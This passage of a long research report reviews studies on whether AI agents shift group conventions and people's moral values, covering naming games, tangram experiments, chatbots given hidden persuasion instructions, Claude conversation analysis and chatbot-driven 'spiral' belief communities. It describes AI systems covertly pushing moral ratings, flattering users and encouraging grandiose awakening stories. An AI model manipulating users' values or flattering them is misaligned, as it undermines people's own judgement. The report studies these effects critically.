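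The players in this model respond only to what they hear, so a single very talkative player who supplies a quarter of everything they hear has the same effect as a quarter of the population saying "Mary". A single AI system could therefore have the influence of a large minority. But it would have to stick to its choice whatever others said, and most assistants adapt to the person they are talking to. A government or company could deliberately prevent them from adapting. Centola and colleagues had already pointed to China's government, which gets people to post anonymously on social media to shift the conversation, and using copies of a language model would be cheaper.

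### How unbiased agents become a biased group

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with language models and no people. Each population had 24 copies of the same model, which chose from ten single letters as names. Each agent could see its last five rounds, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by about round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer.

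Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if the agents had no favourite. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the choice to two letters, Q and M. With no history to go on, an agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet populations of these agents tended to settle on M.

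The bias comes from how an agent responds to a confusing history. After a match in round one, it nearly always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's. This treats the letters alike, so the choices in round two are still about even. By round three some agents have failed twice:

- An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, goes back to M 85% of the time.
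- An agent with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, goes back to Q only 45% of the time.

Across the eight most likely histories at this stage, the agents choose M an average of 56.3% of the time. From then on, they encounter M more often, so choosing M leads to more matches, and each match makes an agent more likely to repeat its choice.

A developer who tested one agent at a time would have missed this preference, because it appears only once the agent has a history with others. Nobody at Meta wanted M to win. In this report's terms, the result is drift, though it tends to go the same way each time. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) mentions a related finding by De Marzo and colleagues, that conformity can misalign a group of AI agents even when each is aligned individually.

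The tipping points were also very different from the human one. The committed group needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and favoured different letters, so their particular biases probably won't carry over to newer models, but the lesson for testing still applies because it doesn't depend on which letter wins.

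### From "rabbit" to "triangle"

The most direct test of premise 3 mixes people and AI agents in the same group, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Each group of 24 spent 40 rounds describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each round, members met in random pairs and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more money the more similar the two sentences were. The people came from Chinese universities and knew that some partners might be AI. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a Chinese model that can read images.

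The researchers varied how many of the 24 members were agents. They measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were, after adjusting for how similar each member usually was to the others.

| Agents | People | Share of agents | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | about 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.725 |

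Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. With three agents, the group agreed slightly better than people did on their own, and the agents seemed to adapt to the people. With eight or 12, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards the people's, but the group agreed less. With 18, the group again agreed strongly, and it settled on the agents' way of describing the figure.

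The two strong agreements had very different content. The lasting words included "rabbit" and "sit" in the group with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" in the group with 18. Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 on how far they compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Descriptions of the figure doing something disappeared. A language model did this scoring, but two other models gave the same pattern.

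The figure does consist of triangles, just as Ana was told the truth about how often home carers fall ill. But "rabbit" is easier to remember and pass on, and people who learn to see triangles may stop noticing the rabbit.

Chen and colleagues also tried to work out whether agents or people had supplied the surviving words and ideas. For each one, they compared how often agents and people used it in the three rounds after it first appeared, adjusting for how many of each there were. A score of 50% means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. With eight agents in the group, the score for words was 60.7%, so an agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much as a person. Because the score adjusts for group size, it doesn't mean that the agents supplied 60.7% of the words.

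The same eight agents scored only about 36% for ideas (clusters of similar descriptions), which was below their share of the group. With 18 agents the score for ideas was 100%, meaning that no person had used any of the surviving ideas in the rounds when those ideas were new. It took far fewer agents to influence the group's wording than to influence what the group took the figure to be.

In the group with eight agents, when the researchers told the agents to imitate their partners more, the group agreed about as well as before, but the agents' influence on ideas fell relative to their influence on words. When the researchers told the agents to stick to their own descriptions, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence on ideas relative to words more than doubled. A few sentences of instructions, which the people never saw, were enough to change whose ideas survived, and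 a company could steer a group in the same way.

The third change was to use a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Consensus rose from 0.534 to 0.725, and the agents had less influence on ideas. Chen and colleagues explain that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from one round to the next, so people had less to converge on. Comparing two sizes of one model can't show that a superintelligent system would influence people much more, and a more capable system might also be better at noticing that its partner sees a rabbit.

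### Did people resist?

After the game, each person looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether the partner had been human or AI, and rated on a five-point scale how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Thinking the partner was an AI lowered this rating by about 0.46 points. But in the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI. People in this group also agreed less with the final description than those in the group with three agents did.

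Chen and colleagues conclude that people resist AI at first and gradually give in to pressure to conform. That may be right, but the evidence comes from comparing different people in different groups, not from tracking the same people over time, and the reversal is based on six people.

The bigger problem is that each condition had only one group. The statistical tests treat the 24 members as independent, but by round 40 they had spent the whole game copying one another. If others copy one person's clever "rabbit" early on, the whole group's score can rise. Another 24 people playing without AI might have scored 0.60 or 0.75, and the experiment gives no way to estimate how likely that is.

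Some of the findings are more reliable than others. The low score with eight agents has more support than it seems, because the groups with imitative and stubborn agents, which also had eight agents and used the same model, agreed no better, or worse. The improvement with three agents and the recovery with 18 each depend on a single group. The change from animals to geometry is probably too large to be luck, and another laboratory has seen the same difference.

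### When people and AI fail to agree

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used tangrams in a harder game. One player described a figure and the other had to find it among ten. Partners swapped roles and stayed together for 50 turns. Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% correct, while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to six. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56% to 99%, but still used 56 words. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

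People and GPT-5 agents described the figures differently, much as in Chen's groups. People compared figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, in 68% of their descriptions to each other, while GPT-5 agents did so in 5% of theirs. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to be brief and use comparisons, its messages became as short as a person's, and its partners could no longer reliably tell it was an AI. But mixed pairs were still much less accurate than human pairs.

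This finding limits what we can conclude from Chen's results. Chen's players earned money for writing similar sentences and never had to find the figure, so two players who both wrote "triangle and square" earned as much as two who both wrote "rabbit". Jones's players had to understand each other. A group can adopt an AI system's words without coming to see things as the system represents them, and for now people and AI seem better at using the same words than at using them to refer to the same things. GPT-5 was over a year old by late 2026, so newer models may do better.

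Another experiment found that AI had almost no effect on a group's norms. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three and added a computer program to each group as a fourth member. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing less. Some groups believed that the fourth member was human, and others believed that it was an AI.

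The label changed what people gave by less than five tokens. It didn't detectably change what they considered acceptable to give, or whether they cooperated in a different game afterwards. More surprisingly, the program's behaviour had no detectable effect, although it made up 25% of the group and always gave everything in some groups and nothing in others.

This result doesn't contradict the tipping point in the naming game. Players in this experiment saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the fourth member was doing, and copying it wouldn't have earned them anything. The program was also a fixed script that couldn't talk. The experiment is good evidence that calling a participant an AI needn't change a group's norms, but it is little guide to the effect of a participant that argues and explains.

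People may do the opposite of what AI agents do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 20 choose repeatedly between two roads. Each road got slower as more players took it. Before each choice, everyone learned which road had been emptier and read a warning that others might now switch to it. GPT agents avoided the emptier road and crowded onto the other. In 24 mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 44 minutes for the people and 80 minutes for the agents.

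### Do values spread like names?

Nobody in these experiments had any reason to care whether a face was called Mary or a tangram was called a rabbit. Xie and colleagues wrote that their model suits opinions people can change without losing much. People often have a great deal to lose by changing their values, and they already hold some when the conversation starts. For example, someone who believes that children have a duty to care for their parents at home may have given up a career to do so.

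High stakes seem to make shared standards harder to change. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) had people spend 30 days playing a game in which the group could lose everything if its members contributed too little. A higher risk of loss produced stronger norms, which also held up better when the risk later changed. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that even when many people privately want a norm to change, whoever moves first often suffers for it. The first daughter in a village to choose a nursing home may lose her friends, which is a much greater loss than the ten cents a player loses for typing the wrong name.

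People with firm values also behave like a committed minority. In the naming game, a single player who always says "dax" is enough to prevent complete agreement on "wug". An AI system that tried to change a whole society's view of family duty would face millions of people, including many parents, who hold to their own view just as firmly.

A more basic difference is that the naming game rewards people only for matching. If Ana were the last person alive who spoke her language, her words would be useless, but she could still look after her father. Some of what keeps her to her standard depends on other people, such as what her sister and the neighbours would say, and that part could tip much as a name does. She would hold to the rest even if nobody else did. That is what most people mean by a value, and the naming game doesn't model it.

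*Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* notes that people often go along with behaviour that contradicts their own preferences. In a small example, the six people among Chen's 18 agents wrote about triangles but agreed less with the result. There is no sign that their values changed along with their convention.

Simulated societies can't yet provide strong evidence about how real ones would change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 AI characters the backgrounds and values of real people from the World Values Survey, and had them discuss topics such as the retirement age. From the start, more than half failed to express their assigned values. If the characters in a simulated village like this changed their views on nursing homes, that would be weak evidence about what a real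 village would do.

Conventions might still turn into values over time. People who have to use a vocabulary every day may start to think in it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a proposal that habits from talking to chatbots carry over into how people treat each other. Conventions might also become values through newcomers, who learn them without knowing that anyone ever objected, as the children in Berger and Luckmann's example did with their parents' routine.

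The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested this second route in 1961. They sat people in a dark room with a still point of light that seems to move, and had accomplices greatly exaggerate how far it moved. New people then replaced the accomplices and the older members one by one. The exaggeration persisted for several generations of newcomers after the last accomplice left, but with each generation the estimates moved closer to what people see on their own, until the accomplices' influence was gone.

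These newcomers could check what they had learned against what they saw. Someone who grows up with Ana's new standard can see whether a father is lonely or a daughter exhausted, but can't check by observation how much loneliness a daughter is obliged to prevent. So an imposed standard like Ana's could last much longer than an imposed estimate of how far a light has moved.

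## Do conversations with AI change what people value?

Ana's standard changed over three years of evening conversations. No experiment has followed anyone for that long, but in 2026 three research teams measured people's moral views before and after much shorter conversations with language models. All three found that the views changed. Two teams still found a change two weeks later, while the third found that the change had disappeared by the next task.

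The teams didn't all measure the same thing. One measure is a person's answer to a particular dilemma, which can change because she sees the case differently, even if her standards stay the same. Another is her stated priorities, such as how much she says success matters compared with tradition. These are closer to values, but they are still only what she says at one time. Conduct is harder to measure because researchers have to observe what she does when something is at stake.

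### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job poorly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

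The instructions described the chatbot as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. It could try to lower a rating by asking about the pressure on the manager or whether anyone could put things right, or try to raise one by asking about the people harmed.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
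| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (harmless chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Psychologists often report such changes as Cohen's *d*, which expresses them in standard deviations, and by convention they call 0.8 large. The shift towards leniency had a *d* of 0.83 straight after the chat and 1.05 two weeks later. The shift towards strictness was larger, at 1.58 and then more than 2. The changes look smaller in the ratings themselves, where the lenient shift was about two thirds of a point on a nine-point scale.

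The two-week result is also less secure than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice, because an extreme rating partly reflects a passing mood. This effect, called regression to the mean, can't be seen in the average for the harmless chats, because falls in the high ratings offset rises in the low ones.

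Teng and colleagues saw this problem and separated the harmless-chat ratings that had started above 5 from those that had started below it. Right after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had moved, so the persuasion did have an effect. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the harmless chats fell too, while the targeted ones stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the two narrowed. They tested the two periods separately. Comparing the total change from first rating to last would have shown how much of the gap was left.

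A second difficulty is that participants in the harmless chats didn't discuss the act. Participants had 13 seconds to give their first rating, and five minutes of thinking about the manager's side and his colleagues' side might moderate a snap judgement even if the chatbot wasn't trying to change it. A balanced discussion of the same act would have been a better comparison.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the harmless one, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of its influence. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that someone is trying to influence them and still like that person.

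Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the chats that encouraged leniency had no detectable effect on these ratings. If people had adopted a looser standard about favouring relatives, they might also have wanted a milder punishment for the manager. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgement. Both points are fair, but the result also fits the more modest interpretation that people changed their minds about this manager without changing their standards.

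### Giving a model a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a general moral outlook instead of a target. One version was deontological, meaning it reasoned from rules such as never intentionally harming an innocent person. The other was utilitarian, meaning it recommended whatever would do the most good overall.

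In the first of the experiment's three waves, 124 people answered 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, in about 49 exchanges per person, and answered again. Two weeks after that they answered the dilemmas once more, alone.

To score the answers, Lyu and colleagues used a method from the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm would do a great deal of good, so the two theories disagree. An example would be torturing a prisoner to find a bomb in a crowded station. In the other ten the harm would achieve little, as if the bomb contained only paint, and both theories reject it. The method assumes that a person goes by consequences with probability *U*, and that when she doesn't, she follows a rule against harm with probability *D*. She should then reject harm at these rates:

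- When the harm would achieve little: *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*
- When the harm would do a lot of good: (1 − *U*)*D*

*U* is the difference between the two rates, and *D* can then be calculated from either line. Suppose someone rejects 7 of the 10 pointless harms and 3 of the 10 useful ones. Her *U* is 0.4, and her *D* is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. If she later rejects 8 and 2, her *U* rises to 0.6 and her *D* is still 0.5. She now gives more weight to consequences, but when consequences don't decide the matter, she is as attached to rules as before.

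Each model moved people towards its own theory and left the other score roughly unchanged. The group that talked to the rule-based model went from −0.23 to 0.60 on the standardised rule score, then fell to 0.37 two weeks later. The other group went from −0.24 to 0.60 on the consequence score, then fell to 0.44. About 72% of the first shift and 81% of the second remained after two weeks. The difference between the groups shrank from a *d* of 0.90 to 0.53 on the rule score and from 0.98 to 0.73 on the consequence score.

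This is stronger evidence than the Hong Kong result because everyone discussed the same dilemmas for a similar time, so neither repetition nor extra thought can easily explain why the two groups diverged. But the last wave reused the same 20 dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting change as people having internalised a moral outlook, but participants could also have remembered their earlier answers, such as choosing torture in the torture case, and repeated them.

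Their second experiment went a little way towards ruling this out. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based model, the utilitarian model or no AI. Compared with no AI, the rule-based model raised rule scores by a *d* of 0.77, and the utilitarian model raised consequence scores by 0.67. Participants then said how far they agreed with 11 public policies that the models hadn't argued for or against, and how likely they were to vote for them. The policies overlapped in subject with Conway and Gawronski's dilemmas, though, which include cases about abortion, vaccines and torture.

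People with higher rule scores tended to be less supportive of nearly every policy on the list, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues explain the lower support for such different policies by pointing out that all of them were new, and that people who care most about not breaking moral rules would rather leave things as they are than take part in something that might be wrong. They estimate that the rule-based model, by raising rule scores, lowered agreement with the abortion policy by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no such effect on any policy.

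The half-point estimate combines the model's effect on the rule score with the link between that score and the policy answers. It assumes that no third trait, such as religious belief, produces part of that link. That assumption could be wrong, because the researchers assigned people to models at random but couldn't do the same with rule scores. The policy questions also came straight after the dilemmas, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the effect on policy views lasted.

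Lyu and colleagues point out that a company could give its model firm moral principles only to keep it from doing harm, and still pass those principles on to its users. This would be drift even though the company chose the principles deliberately, because it wouldn't be trying to change its users' values.

### A model told to advocate nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether values also move when nobody instructs the model to favour anything. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 200 American adults, who each wrote advice on three real dilemmas from an online forum. All three set someone's own interests against other people's. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

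Participants handled the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The instructions described the model as a "thinking partner", told it not to recommend anything or advocate any value, and left the decision to the participant. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma.

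After each dilemma, participants completed part of a standard values questionnaire, rating how similar they were to descriptions of people with various goals. Rahman and colleagues grouped the values into personal focus (ambition, power, independence and novelty) and social focus (tradition, security and care for others), then compared the two. They subtracted each participant's average rating from each of that participant's scores, so that the results reflected priorities rather than a tendency to give high ratings.

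Participants leaned slightly towards social focus at first. After the conversations, the three AI groups had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the readers had, on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). All three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes ambition and power. People reported caring about others almost as much as before, but they gave more weight to getting ahead, so care for others became less important by comparison.

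By the third dilemma, the difference between the AI groups and the readers had almost disappeared. About two thirds of the narrowing came from the AI groups moving back, and the rest came from the readers, who had slowly moved towards personal focus without talking to anyone.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the models' own slant, since other researchers have found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of rich Western populations. That is plausible but unproven. Participants used words and ideas from their conversations in their written advice, but those who borrowed more didn't shift more. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading, and spending extra time on a young man's scholarship may itself lead people to think more about ambition. A group that talked to another person, or wrote notes alone for the same time,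 would have helped to separate these explanations.

If the models were responsible, this is a small case of drift, since the instructions named no value and the three companies presumably didn't coordinate. The shift could matter even though it faded quickly. A woman who talks to an assistant about a job in another city may accept the job that evening, and she will still have moved when her priorities return to normal. Ana talked to hers most evenings, so a temporary shift would have had little time to wear off. Nobody has tested whether such shifts add up over months of use or whether people get used to them.

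### Why did some shifts last and others fade?

| Study | Model's instructions | Later test | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Move a rating in a set direction | Same scenarios | 14 to 16 days | All of the shift, before allowing for regression to the mean |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reason from one moral theory | Same dilemmas | Two weeks | About 72 to 81% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Advocate nothing | New dilemma and new questions | Next task, same session | Nothing detectable |

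Time alone can't explain the pattern, because the shift that vanished was measured after the shortest delay. One possible explanation is that persuasion leaves people with arguments. Someone persuaded that saving five lives justifies taking one can use the argument again, whereas Rahman's participants hadn't accepted any particular conclusion.

Memory is another possible explanation. Seeing the manager and his relative again after two weeks could easily remind a participant of what she decided last time. Rahman's third dilemma was about different people with a different problem, so participants had no earlier decision about it to recall.

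Rahman and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on what they measured. They think a person's general ranking of values changes over years, while a conversation briefly makes some of those values more active than others. This fits their own result, but the general ranking may be easier to change than their explanation suggests. They cite an earlier 30-minute intervention, without AI, that encouraged people to care more about others. Its effect on reported values was still detectable four weeks later. This suggests that a deliberate attempt can shift people's stated priorities for weeks, which counts in favour of the first explanation.

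The three experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because those with persuasive models used familiar cases at follow-up, while those with neutral models used a new case. A further experiment could have people discuss one set of dilemmas with a persuasive model, then two weeks later answer different dilemmas that involve the same principle. If the conversation still affected their answers, that would be much stronger evidence that their values had changed. Ana's new standard would pass such a test, since she applies it to her sister as well as to herself.

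### What people do is harder to measure

Teng and Lyu measured answers to dilemmas and Rahman measured stated priorities, so none of the three teams observed how people behaved. Lyu's question about voting came closest, but participants only imagined that their local government was considering the policies. Rahman's participants wrote real advice, though the researchers didn't score whether it favoured personal or social interests. Experiments on political persuasion have shown that models can change people's opinions on particular issues, but the experiments don't show what people do afterwards.

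People often fail to act on their moral judgements, so a change in judgement may not change behaviour. Someone who now rates a manager's favouritism 6 instead of 7 for wrongness may be as unwilling as ever to hire her own cousin. People can also change what they do long before they admit to a new principle. A son might visit his mother less and less for years while still saying that family comes first.

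Records of ordinary conversations contain a little more about how people act, since people sometimes return to tell an assistant what they did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic or with its data, which gave them access to the conversations. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw summaries.

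### How often do people hand over their moral judgement?

Sharma and colleagues looked for three ways a conversation might lead someone astray: giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements, or getting them to act against their own values. They call the second risk "value judgment distortion potential". It arises when users hand over moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the AI, whose values could then override theirs.

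The ratings measure potential, so they depend on how much the user hands over to the AI, whatever happens afterwards. A patient who relies entirely on a doctor is similarly open to bad advice, even if the doctor always gives good advice. The rating is mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on a moral question, moderate if the AI regularly decides what is right or wrong (for instance, when someone asks to be told whether they are a good person), and severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI.

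Severe cases were rare. Each of the three kinds occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations, and the most common, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have between 10,000 and 100,000 with severe potential to distort value judgments.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. All these figures are approximate. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model's ratings matched a person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

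In the more serious cases that involved values, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong and seldom argued with the assistant's answers. The assistant judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners toxic or narcissistic, and told users what they deserved. In one group of conversations, users asked whether they owed a parent anything, and the assistant told them they didn't, without helping them work out what they themselves thought about family obligation.

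Ana would probably not have appeared among these cases. Her assistant never told her what she owed her father, and she never asked. It talked about loads and boundaries, which would probably count as mild at most on this scale. The method is good at finding people who hand over their moral judgement, but it can easily miss people whose judgement changes because of the words they have become used to.

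In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds. This supports one part of the drift explanation of Ana's case, in which users reward a certain kind of talk and training then produces more of it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, a program that developers often use in training to score responses as a stand-in for human approval, favours responses that take over the user's judgement. They had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that invited the assistant to do this, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. They then generated 32 responses to each and checked which ones a standard preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring responses barely changed how often the assistant took over the user's judgement, so this preference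 model would have neither worsened the problem nor corrected it.

### Why regret is a poor test

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where the potential for harm had led to actual harm. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), and that users had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). In many of those 270, the user had sent a message the AI wrote, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it. In the main sample, they detected no cases where a value judgement had actually been distorted.

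A conversation counted as a distorted value judgement only if the user adopted a value because of the AI and then expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, for that reason. If the user thought the change over and stood by it, the rating model was instructed to class it as "genuine moral learning". The rule has a sensible motive, because people do learn from conversations and not every change of mind is harmful. But it means the method can find only changes that the person has already begun to reject.

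The search for false beliefs shows how many cases requiring regret could miss. In that search, the researchers counted users who had plainly come to believe something untrue, such as that intelligence agencies were following them, whether or not they regretted it. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, so requiring regret would have excluded them. For values, there is no agreed list of true answers, and philosophers disagree about what makes a value authentic, so the researchers relied on the user's own verdict. But a person whose values have changed will judge that change by her new values.

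Ana is content with her new standard, and so are nearly all the islanders who came to rank obedience above friendship. Someone looking for regret would find it only in Vera, whose values never changed.

Even people who come to regret a change may take years to do so, and Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. Someone who realises in March that a chatbot talked her out of a friendship in December is unlikely to go back to the old conversation and say so. The researchers acknowledge this, and compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

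We can conclude little from the null result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI distorted a value judgement in one conversation in 10,000, or 150 cases in the sample. If one in a hundred of those users regretted it and said so before the conversation ended, the researchers should expect to find 1.5 cases and would have about a 22% chance of finding none. If only one in a thousand did so, the chance of finding none would be 86%, compared with 100% if AI had distorted no values. Finding none is therefore some evidence against frequent distortion that people quickly regret, but almost no evidence about distortion they never regret.

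These figures assume that the detector works, which nobody has established. The researchers checked their other two detectors against a few real examples, but they found no real example of a distorted value judgement to check this one against. They also report that conversations with actual value judgement distortion got low ratings in the separate feedback sample, which implies that the detector flagged some there. They don't explain how this fits with finding no examples.

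We would also expect no regret if the assistant had left everybody's values alone or changed them for the better, so none of this is a reason to think that the distortion is happening unseen. Regret can also make a good change look like a distortion. A man who stops hitting his children after talking to an assistant, and whose brothers then mock him for it, may say that the machine talked him into something that isn't really him.

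A better study would measure people's values before they start using an assistant, randomly assign some of them to use it less or not at all, and a year later test everyone on new cases and check what they have actually done. It could also ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome or dread. Researchers could then judge later changes by a standard the assistant hadn't influenced. If Ana had taken part, she might have written at the start that she dreaded becoming someone who paid strangers to look after her father. A year or two later, she might have read that answer and felt sorry for her earlier self.

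## Have AI systems already produced myths or beliefs that people live by?

The experiments on moral views followed individuals, and a person can change her standards without sharing a new belief with anyone. A myth needs many people who use it to explain how they live. Harari expects AI to write the scriptures of new religions. The closest examples so far are a Buddhist-style text that a chatbot wrote in 2025, online communities that grew around spiritual conversations with chatbots, and a lobster religion that AI agents posted about in early 2026.

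### A scripture on request

In April 2025 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who also works part-time for Google, had a long conversation with ChatGPT about consciousness. He asked it to play a newly conscious being and imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. Then he asked it to recite Maitreya's message to humanity, a "Xeno Sutra" so alien that "no human alive today can grasp its full meaning". ChatGPT produced four versions, and Shanahan kept the one with the most striking imagery.

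*The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) gives this text the close commentary that scholars usually give to canonical scripture. The text's twelve verses mix Buddhist ideas with physics and computing. They include a mantra of four syllables, which stand for a fracture, a mirror that "remembers the face it has never seen", lightning and a hush. The commentators read the mantra as a history of the cosmos in which the world splits into self and other, thought turns back on itself and gets confused, the Buddha's insight strikes, and silence follows. In a later verse, the instruction to a reader in a library is "choose none, read all". The commentators take this as a description of language model training, in which the model learns from the whole library and can't pick its books.

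They argue that the text has meaning because readers gain something from giving it this kind of attention. They also searched the web for 27 of its phrases and found nothing for 21 of them, so the chatbot wasn't simply copying. They conclude that readers can find meaning and value in the sutra, but say they are "not making a claim here about where meaning and value come from". The source could be the model, Shanahan's prompts, the people whose writing the model learned from, or the readers.

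That makes the conclusion hard to deny but also rather weak, because good readers can find meaning in almost anything. In 1943 two Australian poets, James McAuley and Harold Stewart, quickly wrote some deliberately senseless poems and sent them to a magazine as the work of a dead mechanic called Ern Malley. The editor hailed Malley as a major poet, and some critics still think the poems are good. A stronger test of the sutra would have been to give scholars all four versions, mixed with pastiches by human writers, without telling them which was which.

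The sutra is weak evidence for premise 4, that AI could contribute something beyond human understanding, because Shanahan had asked for a text that nobody could fully grasp. The chatbot wrote one that sounds that way, but three people then explained it at length.

Nobody lives by the Xeno Sutra. Shanahan and his co-authors present it as fiction, compare using AI for spiritual purposes to taking a mind-altering drug, and advise people to check their ideas with family, friends or human teachers. They also point out that anyone could generate four hundred more sutras at the press of a button. This abundance makes it harder to found a religion, because a scripture unites people partly by giving them all the same text to read.

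### Spirals and flames

People can share myths or beliefs without a common text if their chatbots keep returning to the same themes. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) traced the imagery in two long conversations Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The model drew on Hinduism, Buddhism, Gnosticism, New Age writing and *The Matrix*, but on hardly anything specifically Islamic. Much of what it wrote was quotation or remix. Shanahan chose the themes and kept urging the model to be bolder. Singler, who has done fieldwork in new religious movements, would avoid such prompting when interviewing a human believer.

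By 2025 other people were having such conversations and taking them more literally. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes online "spiral" communities whose members believe that a digital awakening is under way. In *Moltbook*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander outlines the usual story. A chatbot announces in flowery language that the light of consciousness has awakened it. It calls its human partner the Flamebearer, and the two must complete an initiation together before they awaken others.

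The chatbots wrote much of this material in conversation with their users, and the users published it. These users write a great deal, share symbols and a posting style, and assure one another that the awakening is real. This material is closer than the sutra to a myth people live by, because people believe it and spend time on it. But nobody has a reliable count of the believers, and Pollak and colleagues say it is unclear how far the online groups correspond to anything offline.

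It is also hard to tell how much of the story comes from the users. Some members date their change of outlook to April 2025, the month OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too eager to agree with and flatter users. ChatGPT had also just begun to remember earlier conversations. Pollak and colleagues suggest treating this period as an unintended natural experiment, but it would be a poor one because two things changed at once and nobody has measured whether the number of believers jumped.

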